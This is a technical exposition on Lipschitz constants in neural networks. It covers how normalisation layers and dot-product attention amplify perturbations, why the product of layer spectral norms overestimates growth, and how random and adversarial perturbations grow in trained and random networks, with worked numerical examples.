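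Transformers use normalisation layers that compute their statistics from each input, during both training and testing. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square value, and LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. If a vector $x$ has root-mean-square value $t$, RMSNorm rescales both $x$ and $-x$ to a root-mean-square value of 1, which multiplies the distance between them by $1/t$. This factor grows without bound as $t$ approaches zero. Adding $\epsilon$ under the square root caps it at $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is 316 for the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. LayerNorm has the same problem with vectors whose coordinates are all nearly equal, because subtracting the mean leaves a vector close to zero.

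Normalisation layers barely amplify small perturbations on ordinary inputs. For example, if the root-mean-square value of the input $x$ is 1, RMSNorm leaves a small perturbation perpendicular to $x$ almost unchanged and removes one parallel to $x$. The global Lipschitz constant is large because of inputs that may never occur in practice.

### Exponential growth with orthogonal weights

Near-degenerate inputs can also cause growth that builds up over many layers. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) study batch normalisation with statistics computed from the current batch. The input is a whole batch $X$, with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every row, and then divides each column by its length, with no other activation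 function. They prove that for every depth $m$, some choice of orthogonal weights gives a Lipschitz constant of at least $Ce^{\gamma m}$, where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants.

A batch of two examples with two features shows how this can happen. Let the two columns be $a$ and $b$, both of length 1, with a very small angle $\theta$ between them. A rotation by 30 degrees replaces them with

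$$0.866\,a + 0.5\,b \quad\text{and}\quad -0.5\,a + 0.866\,b .$$

Since $a$ and $b$ are almost equal, the new columns have lengths of about 1.37 and 0.37. Their main parts still point the same way, but the second column has lost most of its main part and kept most of its sideways part. After normalisation the angle between the columns is $\theta/\cos 60° = 2\theta$. Ten such layers multiply the angle by 1,024, as long as it remains small. Columns that start out identical stay identical at every depth, so the two batches end far apart even though they were almost equal at the start.

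The general proof follows the same plan. One batch is rank-deficient, meaning that at least one of its columns is a linear combination of the others, and neither rotation nor rescaling can raise its rank. The other batch has full rank but starts exponentially close to the first. With well-chosen rotations, its columns become steadily closer to perpendicular, until its smallest singular value exceeds a fixed number. Its distance from any rank-deficient matrix is at least that singular value, so the two batches end up at least a fixed distance apart.

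The growth is consistent with the product bound, which must include a factor for each normalisation layer. The orthogonal matrices each have norm 1, so multiplying only their norms gives 1 at any depth, which is not a valid bound for this network. In the example, dividing the shorter column by 0.366 multiplies changes to it by 2.73. Over ten layers, these local factors multiply to about 23,000, well above the actual growth.

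The growth rate guaranteed by the theorem's proof is modest. For two features, one choice of the proof's constants gives a lower bound of $0.71 \times 1.049^m$, or about 86 for 100 layers. A large Lipschitz constant is also unsurprising, since without $\epsilon$ even a single normalisation layer has no finite constant if a column can come close to zero. The 30-degree example is more informative because the growth still compounds when no column comes near zero.

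Soleymani and colleagues also show that the growth can change a prediction. With a suitable linear classifier on top, the rank-deficient batch has a margin that does not shrink with depth, yet an exponentially small perturbation changes its class. They extend the theorem to ReLU networks by adding a shift that keeps every unit active. But the weights and inputs are chosen to produce this growth. In their simulations, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, while random nearby pairs hardly separated, even at the 95th percentile.

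The theorem covers changes to whole batches, but a deployed classifier normally uses stored statistics and treats each image separately. Even so, if we freeze the two scales in the example, each layer multiplies an input's features by a fixed matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2, so a change to one input can still double at every layer. The product bound then includes the frozen scales as constants.

### Experiments on images

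Soleymani and colleagues looked for a similar effect in trained image classifiers with batch normalisation. They used a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels, and such matrices are close to low rank. In CIFAR-10, for example, the first few of the 32 singular components hold most of the energy.

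They compared four kinds of random noise of equal size. For a 28 by 28 image, noise at level $\sigma$ had a length of exactly $28\sigma$ before they clipped the pixels to the valid range. The first kind changed every pixel independently and raised the rank of the image. The second changed only the singular values. The third added a random offset to each row, and the fourth added one to each column.

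Noise in the singular values did the least damage to accuracy, confidence and margins. In one demonstration, it made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8, but the network still classified it as a 5, whereas barely visible pixel noise made the network misclassify an image with high confidence. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate at low noise but lost accuracy abruptly as noise increased, while matched networks without it tended to decline more gradually.

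These results fit the theorem only loosely, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch and the experiments vary the rank of a single image. Rank alone also cannot explain which noise is harmful. Row and column offsets did much more damage than noise in the singular values, even though the offsets often left the image's rank unchanged or lowered it.

### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

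A transformer represents its input as a sequence of $n$ vectors called tokens. Its self-attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all of them:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,V x_j , \qquad P_{i1}, \ldots, P_{in} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(x_i^\top A x_1, \ldots, x_i^\top A x_n\big) .$$

Here $V$ is a learned matrix and $A$ is a scaled product of two others, the query and key matrices. The size of a perturbation is the Euclidean length of the changes to all tokens together. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but its inputs, the attention scores, are products of pairs of tokens, so their slopes grow with the size of the tokens.

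Let the tokens be single numbers, with $A = V = 1$, and take the three tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$. All the first token's scores are zero, so its weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. Now change the first token from 0 to a small number $t$. Its scores become $t^2$, $ts$ and $-ts$, which shifts weight towards $s$, and the slope of its output at $t = 0$ is

$$\frac{1 + 2s^2}{3} .$$

The slope is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. Finite changes also grow. With $s = 100$, moving the first token by 0.01 moves its output by 57.5, which is 5,750 times as far. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

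Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) for tokens of any dimension and every $\ell^p$ norm, as long as the weight matrices are not zero. The $2s^2/3$ in the slope is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which the general proof also uses. The result still holds when biases are added to the queries and keys.

### Local bounds for attention

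In a real transformer the tokens can't be arbitrarily large, because a normalisation layer usually comes just before attention. RMSNorm with $\gamma_i = 1$ gives every token of dimension $d$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 27.7 for $d = 768$. Attention then has a finite constant, though the normalisation layer brings its own factor. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that if no token is longer than $R$,

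$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n} .$$

When $\|A\|R^2$ is large, doubling the length of the token vectors roughly quadruples the bound, and using four times as many tokens roughly doubles it. With $\|V\| = 1$, $\|A\|R^2 = 100$ and 100 tokens, the bound is about 3,470. Transformers that generate text use masked attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This changes the $4n+1$ in the bound to $n+1$.

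The Lipschitz constant of self-attention can actually grow with $\sqrt{n}$. If every token puts nearly all its weight on the same token, moving that token moves all $n$ outputs by about the same amount, so the combined change is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the change in each output. Castin and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ when $V$ is the identity and $n$ is not astronomically large. For extremely long sequences, they also state a bound that doesn't depend on $n$, but it grows exponentially with $\|A\|R^2$ and is about $10^{89}$ with the values above.

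They also measured local constants with power iteration on the Jacobian, using text from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles in sequences of $n$ tokens, with $n$ up to 100. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ on this text, and as $\sqrt{n}$ on sequences built to make it large. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer texts also produced larger token vectors.

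A transformer block adds the attention output to the block's input, so its factor is 1 plus the product of the normalisation and attention factors. If the attention factor is 3,470 and the normalisation factor is 1, the bound for twelve blocks is about $10^{42}$, excluding their other layers.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the attention weights at a particular input to get a smaller number. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the tokens, the Jacobian at $X$ satisfies

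$$\|J\| \le \|V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\Big) ,$$

where $M_i$ is the Jacobian of softmax for token $i$. They also prove that $\|M_i\| \le p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights in row $i$. This is small when one token has almost all the weight, and also when the weight is spread thinly. It reaches 1/2 when two tokens share the weight equally. On a large vision transformer, ViT-L, it overestimated the true norm by 3.5% on average. The row-sum bound $2p_1(1-p_1)$ overestimated it by 85%.

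The table gives the bound for the earlier case of 100 tokens with $\|A\|R^2 = 100$ and $\|V\| = 1$, assuming that every token has the stated pattern of weights and that $\|X\|$ and $\|P\|$ take their largest possible values. The bound of Castin and colleagues is 3,470 in every row.

| Each token's attention weights | $\lVert M_i\rVert$ | Bound on the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Equal over all 100 tokens | 0.01 | 201 |
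| 98% on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.0198 | 406 |
| Half on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 10,007 |

So either bound can be the smaller. In the worst case the newer bound grows in proportion to $n$, because $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$. The bound also takes a maximum over $i$, so one token with evenly split attention is enough to make it large. Yudin and colleagues nevertheless find it tighter on ViT-L with ImageNet photographs. Their formula applies to a single input, so a guarantee for a ball around that input must also account for how the attention weights vary within the ball.

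Attention layers usually contain several heads, each with its own matrices, and concatenate their outputs. Yudin and colleagues add the bounds of the heads, but the square-root rule for concatenated outputs gives a tighter bound. For twelve heads with equal bounds, it multiplies the bound for one head by $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ instead of 12, before accounting for the matrix that combines the outputs.

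### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues wanted attention for residual blocks that can be run backwards. A sufficient condition is $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi) < 1$, which ordinary attention cannot meet for unrestricted inputs, however small its (non-zero) weights. Their alternative, L2 attention, replaces the score $x_i^\top A x_j$ with minus the squared distance between the transformed tokens, divided by a constant. Distant tokens then receive exponentially little weight. In the three-token example, with weights proportional to $e^{-(x_i - x_j)^2}$, the slope of the first output is

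$$\frac{1 + 4s^2 e^{-s^2}}{1 + 2e^{-s^2}} ,$$

which never exceeds about 1.65, however large $s$ becomes.

L2 attention must use the same matrix for queries and keys, because Kim and colleagues show that with two arbitrary matrices it can lack a finite Lipschitz constant. With one shared matrix, their Euclidean bound grows as $\sqrt{n}\log n$ and doesn't depend on the size of the tokens. For 100 tokens, the factor that depends on $n$ is about 115, which is then multiplied by the norms of the weight matrices. In the $\ell^\infty$ norm, the bound grows only as $\log n$. Dasoulas and colleagues (2021) instead kept attention scores and obtained a finite constant by normalising them with a specially chosen function.

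Dividing ordinary attention by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant also works when token sizes are limited. But if sequences vary in length, a divisor large enough for every length would reduce the layer's output on short sequences to almost nothing, as Castin and colleagues point out. Vision transformers avoid this problem when they cut every image into the same number of patches, because the divisor then has to cover only one length.

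## Why the product of layer norms overestimates the growth

The product bound is exact only if one perturbation, added to one input, grows by the largest possible factor at every layer. The perturbation that one layer stretches most seldom reaches the next layer in the direction which that layer's matrix stretches most, and the activation functions can remove part of the perturbation between layers. The bound is about 1.7 times the true Lipschitz constant for the example network and more than 1,000 times the true constant for one small trained network with ten layers.

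### When the bound is exact

Let $v^{(k)}$ and $u^{(k)}$ be the top right and top left singular vectors of $W_k$. A perturbation grows by the full factor $\|W_1\|$ only if it lies along $v^{(1)}$, and it then comes out along $u^{(1)}$. It passes through a ReLU layer without loss only if every unit with a non-zero entry in $u^{(1)}$ is on. For other activation functions, those units must all be at their steepest slope. The next matrix then stretches the perturbation by the full $\|W_2\|$ only if

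$$u^{(1)} = \pm\, v^{(2)} .$$

The same conditions apply at every later layer, and a single input must satisfy all of them. If several singular values of a matrix tie for largest, any of the tied directions will do. Scaman and Virmaux, who derive the condition, expect the singular vectors of neighbouring layers to be misaligned in practice. A ReLU layer can do little to correct this misalignment, because it multiplies each coordinate of the perturbation by 0 or 1 and so can turn the perturbation towards $v^{(2)}$ only by shortening it.

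The condition is even stricter for tanh units, which are steepest only at a pre-activation of 0. If every pre-activation in the first layer is 0, the layer's outputs are also 0, so the second layer's pre-activations can all be 0 only if that layer's biases are all 0.

The bound becomes exact for the example network if we change the second matrix to the single row $(1, 3)$. The first matrix has $u^{(1)} = (1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, which is the direction the new row stretches most. The bound is then $\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{45} \approx 21.2$. Where both units are on, the Jacobian is $(15, 15)$, whose length is also 21.2.

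*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound for a single layer equals its Lipschitz constant for almost any square weight matrix. Such a matrix is invertible, so some input puts every unit at its steepest slope at the same time. With more units than inputs, there may be no such input. A layer that turns one number $x$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a bound of $\sqrt2$, but at most one of its units is on at a time, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The paper also proves that the bound is exact for an activation followed by a matrix. It can be too large when an activation has a matrix on both sides, which a network needs to approximate arbitrary functions.

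### Misaligned singular vectors

In the example network, $W_1$ sends its most-stretched perturbation out along $(0.32, 0.95)$, while $W_2$ stretches $(1, 0)$ most. The angle between these directions is about 72 degrees. $W_2$ therefore stretches the arriving perturbation by only

$$\sqrt{2^2 \times 0.1 + 1^2 \times 0.9} \approx 1.14$$

instead of 2, and the total growth is $6.71 \times 1.14 \approx 7.65$. An input direction that suits $W_1$ slightly less and $W_2$ slightly more gives 7.91, the true constant.

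Misalignment can make the bound arbitrarily loose even without activation functions. Multiplying an input by a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, then by one with entries 0.1 and 1, leaves it unchanged, but the product of the two norms is 10. Twenty such pairs also leave the input unchanged, but the bound is $10^{20}$. Kuang and colleagues prove that when a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product of the norms is 1 only if every matrix stretches all directions equally.

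Scaman and Virmaux estimate the loss for an idealised network in which the top singular vectors are random and independent, and each matrix's largest singular value is far above the others. The smaller singular values then hardly matter, and the norm of the Jacobian is approximately

$$\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|\Big) \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|\, v^{(k+1)} \cdot D_k u^{(k)} \big| ,$$

where $D_k$ is the diagonal matrix that records which units of layer $k$ are on. The first product is the product bound. Each factor in the second is the sum of $u_i v_i$ over the units that are on, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the entries of $u^{(k)}$ and $v^{(k+1)}$.

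About half of these terms are positive and half negative. The sum is largest if all the units with positive terms are on and the rest are off (or the reverse). In a layer with $n$ units, an entry of a random unit vector behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. The average of $|u_i v_i|$ is the square of this, $2/(\pi n)$. All $n$ terms together have a total absolute value of about $2/\pi$, and the positive ones account for half:

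$$\max_{D_k} \big|\, v^{(k+1)} \cdot D_k u^{(k)} \big| \approx \frac1\pi \approx 0.32 .$$

So even the most favourable activation pattern reduces the growth by a factor of about $\pi$ at each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the bound is too large by a factor of at least $\pi^4 \approx 97$. Most patterns reduce the growth more. In a layer of 100 units, a pattern chosen without regard to the two vectors typically multiplies it by about 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the most favourable pattern.

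To test the prediction, Scaman and Virmaux built networks with 100 units per layer from random orthogonal matrices, setting each layer's largest singular value to 1 and the others to $r$. The product bound for these networks is 1 at every depth. For small $r$, a refined bound that accounts for the misalignment fell with depth at close to the predicted rate.

The gap between the singular values matters a great deal. If the ratio of second to first is $r$ in every layer, their theorem multiplies the bound at each activation layer by at most

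$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 2r}{\pi^2} + 2r + r^2} .$$

This is 0.35 for $r = 0.01$ and 0.54 for $r = 0.1$. Above $r \approx 0.41$ it exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The singular vectors of trained layers are also not independent, so Scaman and Virmaux treat a factor of $\pi$ per layer as the largest improvement their refined bound could give.

In networks with random Gaussian weights, the largest singular values lie close together, so the theorem does not apply. The product bound still becomes looser with every layer. With a common initialisation, in which each weight has standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$ for layers of width $N$, a large square matrix has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the product bound by this amount. But a ReLU layer with such weights preserves the squared length of a vector on average. Dirksen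 and colleagues prove that in very wide networks of this kind with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers, one output and no biases, the true Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, within fixed factors of

$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} .$$

Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8 and the product bound by about 11,600. For networks with biases, the constant provably grows no faster than the square root of the depth under mild conditions. These results describe networks before training.

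### Activation patterns

Because a spectral norm does not depend on the signs of a matrix's columns, the product bound cannot distinguish hidden units that reinforce each other from units that cancel. Replace the example network's second matrix with the row $(1, -1)$, so that the output is the first hidden value minus the second. The product bound is $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{45} \approx 9.49$. The Jacobians for the four activation patterns are:

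| Units on | Jacobian | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $(-1, -5)$ | 5.10 |
| First only | $(3, 0)$ | 3 |
| Second only | $(-4, -5)$ | 6.40 |
| Neither | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |

All four patterns occur for some input, so the true Lipschitz constant is 6.40.

Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm accounts for misalignment, but the result is not a valid upper bound for a ReLU network. Here it gives $\|W_2 W_1\| = 5.10$, which is smaller than the network's Lipschitz constant. This happens because the first unit partly cancels the second when both are on. If the first switches off, the cancellation stops and the output becomes more sensitive to the input.

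The norm of the multiplied matrices is not always a valid lower bound either, although Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) use it as one in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It is valid if some input turns every unit on. But the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ always outputs $x$, so its constant is 1, while its two matrices multiply to 2. For classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that their upper bound was only slightly above this norm, and concluded that the true constant was very close to both. Their result shows that the true constant is not much above the norm, but it could still be well below.

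The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU's slope is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so it would also hold if the slope could be $-1$. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value function $|t|$ in the network above leaves the product bound at 9.49 and gives a true Lipschitz constant of 8.60. The bound is therefore loose for the ReLU version partly because it must also hold for functions that are steeper than any ReLU network with those weights.

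A unit may also be off for every input. Kuang and colleagues give a two-step example:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y) .$$

Since $y$ is never negative, $-1000y$ is never positive, so $z$ is 0 for every input. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is $10^6$. The bound is too large because it uses each ReLU's maximum slope over all possible inputs, while the first unit's output restricts the second to inputs where it stays at 0.

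Their other example is harder to detect. Let $t$ be the output of some unit deep in a network, and let the next layers compute

$$10^6\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - a)\big) .$$

This is constant while $t$ is below $a$, falls with a slope of a million as $t$ goes from $a$ to $a + w$, and is 0 from there on. If $t$ never enters that interval, the result does not depend on the input. Whether $t$ enters it depends on all the earlier layers, so we cannot tell from the weights of these two layers alone.

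### Biases

Biases do not appear in the product bound, and they do not change the true constant of the example network either. $W_1$ is invertible, so adding a bias before the ReLU is equivalent to shifting every input by a fixed amount. All four activation patterns still occur, but in shifted regions of the input space.

Biases matter much more when a layer has more units than the network has inputs. With one input and 100 hidden ReLU units, each unit switches on or off at a single input value. At most 101 of the $2^{100}$ conceivable on/off patterns can therefore occur, and the biases help determine which.

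Kuang and colleagues use networks of this shape to show how much the slope can depend on the biases. In their ReLU example, every hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1, and the outgoing weights alternate between $-1$ and $1$. With 100 units, both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100 for every choice of biases. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the output is always 0. If the units with outgoing weight $-1$ have a bias of 1 and the others have a bias of $-1$, then only the 50 units with negative outgoing weights are on for inputs between $-1$ and 1, and the slope there is $-50$.

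They find the same effect with tanh and sine units. The table gives the results for 100 hidden units of each kind.

| Activation | Product bound | True constant, biases that cancel | True constant, biases that reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanh | 100 | 0 | at least 29 |
| Sine | 100 | 0 | 100 |

All the weights in the sine network equal 1. With zero biases, every unit is steepest at the same input and the bound is exact. With biases alternating between 0 and $\pi$, each unit cancels its neighbour, because $\sin(x + \pi) = -\sin x$. So for the same weights, the bound can be exact or infinitely loose, depending on the biases. Any method that ignores biases must give a bound that holds for the worst choice of them, and Kuang and colleagues point out that some of the more refined methods for trained networks ignore biases too.

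Dirksen and colleagues note that biases can't reduce the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network below that of the same network with its biases set to zero. Let $f$ be the network and $f_0$ the version without biases. Far from the origin the biases become negligible, and $f(tx)/t$ approaches $f_0(x)$ as $t$ grows. Any stretching in $f_0$ therefore also appears in $f$, between inputs far enough from the origin. In the ReLU construction above, the network without biases always outputs 0, so this lower bound allows the constant to fall to zero.

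### Rescaled weights

The product bound can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But this rescaling can change the spectral norms of the two weight matrices, and therefore their product.

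For the example network with its original second matrix, applying this to the first hidden unit with $c = 2$ gives

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The product bound falls from 13.42 to 7.91, which equals the true Lipschitz constant. With $c = 1/100$, the bound rises to about 1,281, even though the function is the same in all three cases. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds. The scaling must differ between units of the same layer to have this effect, because doubling one whole matrix and halving the next leaves the product of their norms unchanged.

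A large product bound may therefore reflect a poor choice of scales rather than any property of the function. Kuang and colleagues measured this effect on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. They used numerical optimisation to find scales that minimised the bound, which fell from 26.78 to 21.94. A method that needs more computation gave a bound of 17.88, so rescaling achieved slightly more than half of that method's reduction.

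Rescaling does not always make the bound tight. With $(1, -1)$ as the second matrix, the best choice of $c$ reduces the bound only from 9.49 to 8.60. No choice of $c$ can reduce it further, because the norms are the same as for the row $(1, 1)$, where the two units' contributions add and the true constant is 8.60.

### Inputs that never occur

Even an exact global Lipschitz constant can overstate the growth at realistic inputs. Suppose the two inputs of the example network are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative. Since $W_1$ has no negative entries, both hidden units are on (or exactly at zero) for every possible image. With $(1, -1)$ as the second matrix, the Lipschitz constant over possible images is 5.10. The global value of 6.40 comes from inputs where the second unit is on and the first is off, which requires a negative brightness.

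The growth also depends on the size of the perturbation. At the input $(-1, -1)$, both units are off, and a perturbation shorter than 1 cannot switch either on, so the layer's output does not change. Between lengths of 1 and about 1.41, a perturbation can switch on only the first unit, whose row of weights has length 3. Only longer perturbations can switch on both units, and the spectral norm of 6.71 applies only when both are on. Avant and Morgansen (2020) use this reasoning to derive an upper bound for each layer in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*. They applied it around particular images to AlexNet and two smaller classifiers, and for small perturbations the bounds were well below the product of the spectral norms. In a single layer, the bound rises towards the spectral norm as the allowed perturbation grows.

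*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) compared local upper bounds with the product bound for four networks with five to ten layers, each around one randomly chosen image, measuring perturbations in the $\ell^\infty$ norm. As the region around the image grew, the local bound rose and then levelled off at a value that holds for all inputs. That value was still orders of magnitude below the product bound, so unrealistic inputs explain only part of the product bound's looseness in those networks.

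### Measured gaps

Measuring looseness requires the true Lipschitz constant, which is rarely available. Scaman and Virmaux approximated it for networks with only two inputs, where they could search a grid of points for the largest Jacobian norm. They trained ReLU networks of different depths, with 20 units in each hidden layer, on 15,000 points from the same kind of random smooth function. The last column shows the looseness spread evenly over the activation layers, which number one fewer than the weight matrices.

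| Weight matrices | Product bound | Grid search | Ratio | Factor per activation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 2.2 |

As depth increases from four weight matrices to ten, the product bound grows 583-fold, while the measured Lipschitz constant grows only 2.6-fold. This is plausible because the networks were all learning similar functions, and a deeper network does not need steeper slopes to fit them. The measured constants come from a grid search, which can miss a steep region, so they are technically lower bounds, but Scaman and Virmaux consider them very good approximations in two dimensions.

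The same experiment gives some idea of the causes. For the ten-layer network, Scaman and Virmaux's refined bound, which accounts for misalignment between neighbouring matrices, is 2,463. This is 7.8 times smaller than the product bound, whereas the idealised calculation predicts a reduction by a factor of $\pi^9 \approx 29{,}800$. The refined bound is still 144 times the measured constant. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from misalignment across longer runs of layers and from activation patterns that the refined bound allows but no input produces. Unrealistic inputs matter much less here. The largest value they found on the data was 10.04, compared with 17.1 on the grid.

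For networks with many inputs, the looseness is much less certain. Scaman and Virmaux also trained convolutional digit classifiers, where a grid search is impossible, so they used simulated annealing (a randomised search) to look for steep points. For the ten-layer classifier, the product bound was $4.5 \times 10^6$ and the steepest point found had a Jacobian norm of 107.8, a ratio of about 42,000. The true looseness could be far smaller, because the search may have missed much steeper points. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, it found only 5.77, a third of the grid value. The refined estimate for the classifier was only 5.4 times below the product bound. If that estimate is reliable, the looseness is between 5.4 and 42,000. For AlexNet, the refined estimate was $5.45 \times 10^6$ and the product bound was $3.62 \times 10^7$, and Scaman and Virmaux left open whether either is close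 to the true constant.

Kuang and colleagues write that the product bound is loose by a factor of $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. The lower figure probably refers to the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who divided the product bound by another upper bound, so the true factor would be at least as large. The higher figure comes from an experiment by Fazlyab and colleagues on a 100-layer network with random, untrained weights. Over 100 layers, a factor of $10^{20}$ is only about 1.6 per layer, less than in any of the trained networks in the table.

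## How much random and adversarial perturbations grow in practice

The product bound limits the growth of the worst perturbation at the worst input, but most perturbations grow much less. At any given input, a perturbation in a random direction typically grows less than one in the worst direction, whose growth factor is the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this norm over all inputs.

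A random direction in $n$ dimensions has, on average, $1/n$ of its squared length along each right singular vector. The average squared stretch of a matrix with $n$ columns is therefore the average of its squared singular values, counting any zeros. Its square root is the root-mean-square stretch,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_n^2}{n}} = \frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt n} .$$

For the matrix $W_1$ of the example network, the root-mean-square growth factor for a random perturbation is $\sqrt{50/2} = 5$, compared with a maximum of 6.71. At the input $(1, -1)$, only the first hidden unit is on, and the network's Jacobian has a single non-zero entry, 6. A random perturbation at this input grows by a root-mean-square factor of 4.24, and the worst one grows by a factor of 6. Both are below the network's Lipschitz constant of 7.91 and the product bound of 13.4.

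The gap between worst-case and random growth widens when a network has many more inputs than outputs. With $n$ inputs and $k$ outputs, the Jacobian has at most $k$ non-zero singular values, so $\|J\|_F \le \sqrt k\,\|J\|$. A perturbation in the worst direction therefore grows at least $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as much as a typical random one. This lower bound is 8.9 for a classifier that gives ten scores to a 28 by 28 image. For the difference between two scores, $k = 1$ and the ratio is exactly $\sqrt n$, which is 28 for the digit image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

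This helps explain why the digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues failed on adversarial perturbations of length 1.6 but made no errors with random noise of length 2.8. If the classifier were linear and each adversarial perturbation pointed along the gradient of the gap between two scores, random noise would typically need a length of about $28 \times 1.6 \approx 45$ to change that gap as much. No two images of this size are more than 28 apart if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

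### Random perturbations in a wide random network

The growth is easy to calculate for untrained networks with random weights. Suppose each layer has $n$ ReLU units, no biases, and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance $2/n$, a common initialization. Each coordinate of $W\delta$ is then Gaussian with variance $2\|\delta\|^2/n$. There are $n$ coordinates, so the squared length of $W\delta$ is $2\|\delta\|^2$ on average.

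ReLU then removes half of this on average. Reversing the signs of all the weights into one unit switches that unit between on and off but leaves the squared change in its pre-activation the same, and both sets of signs are equally likely. The average that remains is $\|\delta\|^2$, the squared length at the start. In a wide layer the actual value is close to the average, so a typical small perturbation keeps about the same length from layer to layer.

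Each of these matrices has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the product bound for ten layers is $2.83^{10} \approx 33{,}000$. A typical small perturbation, however, has about the same length after the ten layers as before them.

### The boundary between shrinking and growing

With other weights or activation functions, a random perturbation can shrink or grow at every layer. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out the rate for layers so wide that averages can replace sums over units. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, the squared length of a small random perturbation changes at each layer by a factor of

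$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(\sqrt q\,z)^2\big] .$$

Here $\rho'$ is the slope of the activation function, $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and $q$ is the average squared pre-activation. For tanh units, $q$ settles to a fixed value, often within four layers.

ReLU has slope 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 3$, a random perturbation grows about 58-fold over twenty layers. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, it shrinks to about a thousandth of its original length, even though each weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2 and so the product bound is about a million.

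Poole and colleagues call networks with $\chi < 1$ ordered and networks with $\chi > 1$ chaotic. Any two nearby inputs become more alike with depth in an ordered network and separate in a chaotic one. They passed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. As the theory predicts, the circle contracted when the weights were small and became tangled when they were large.

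Perturbations in a chaotic tanh network eventually stop growing, because tanh limits the size of each layer's output. The correlation between two inputs approaches a fixed value, typically after about 20 layers. At great depth, the distance between the two outputs therefore no longer depends on how close the inputs were.

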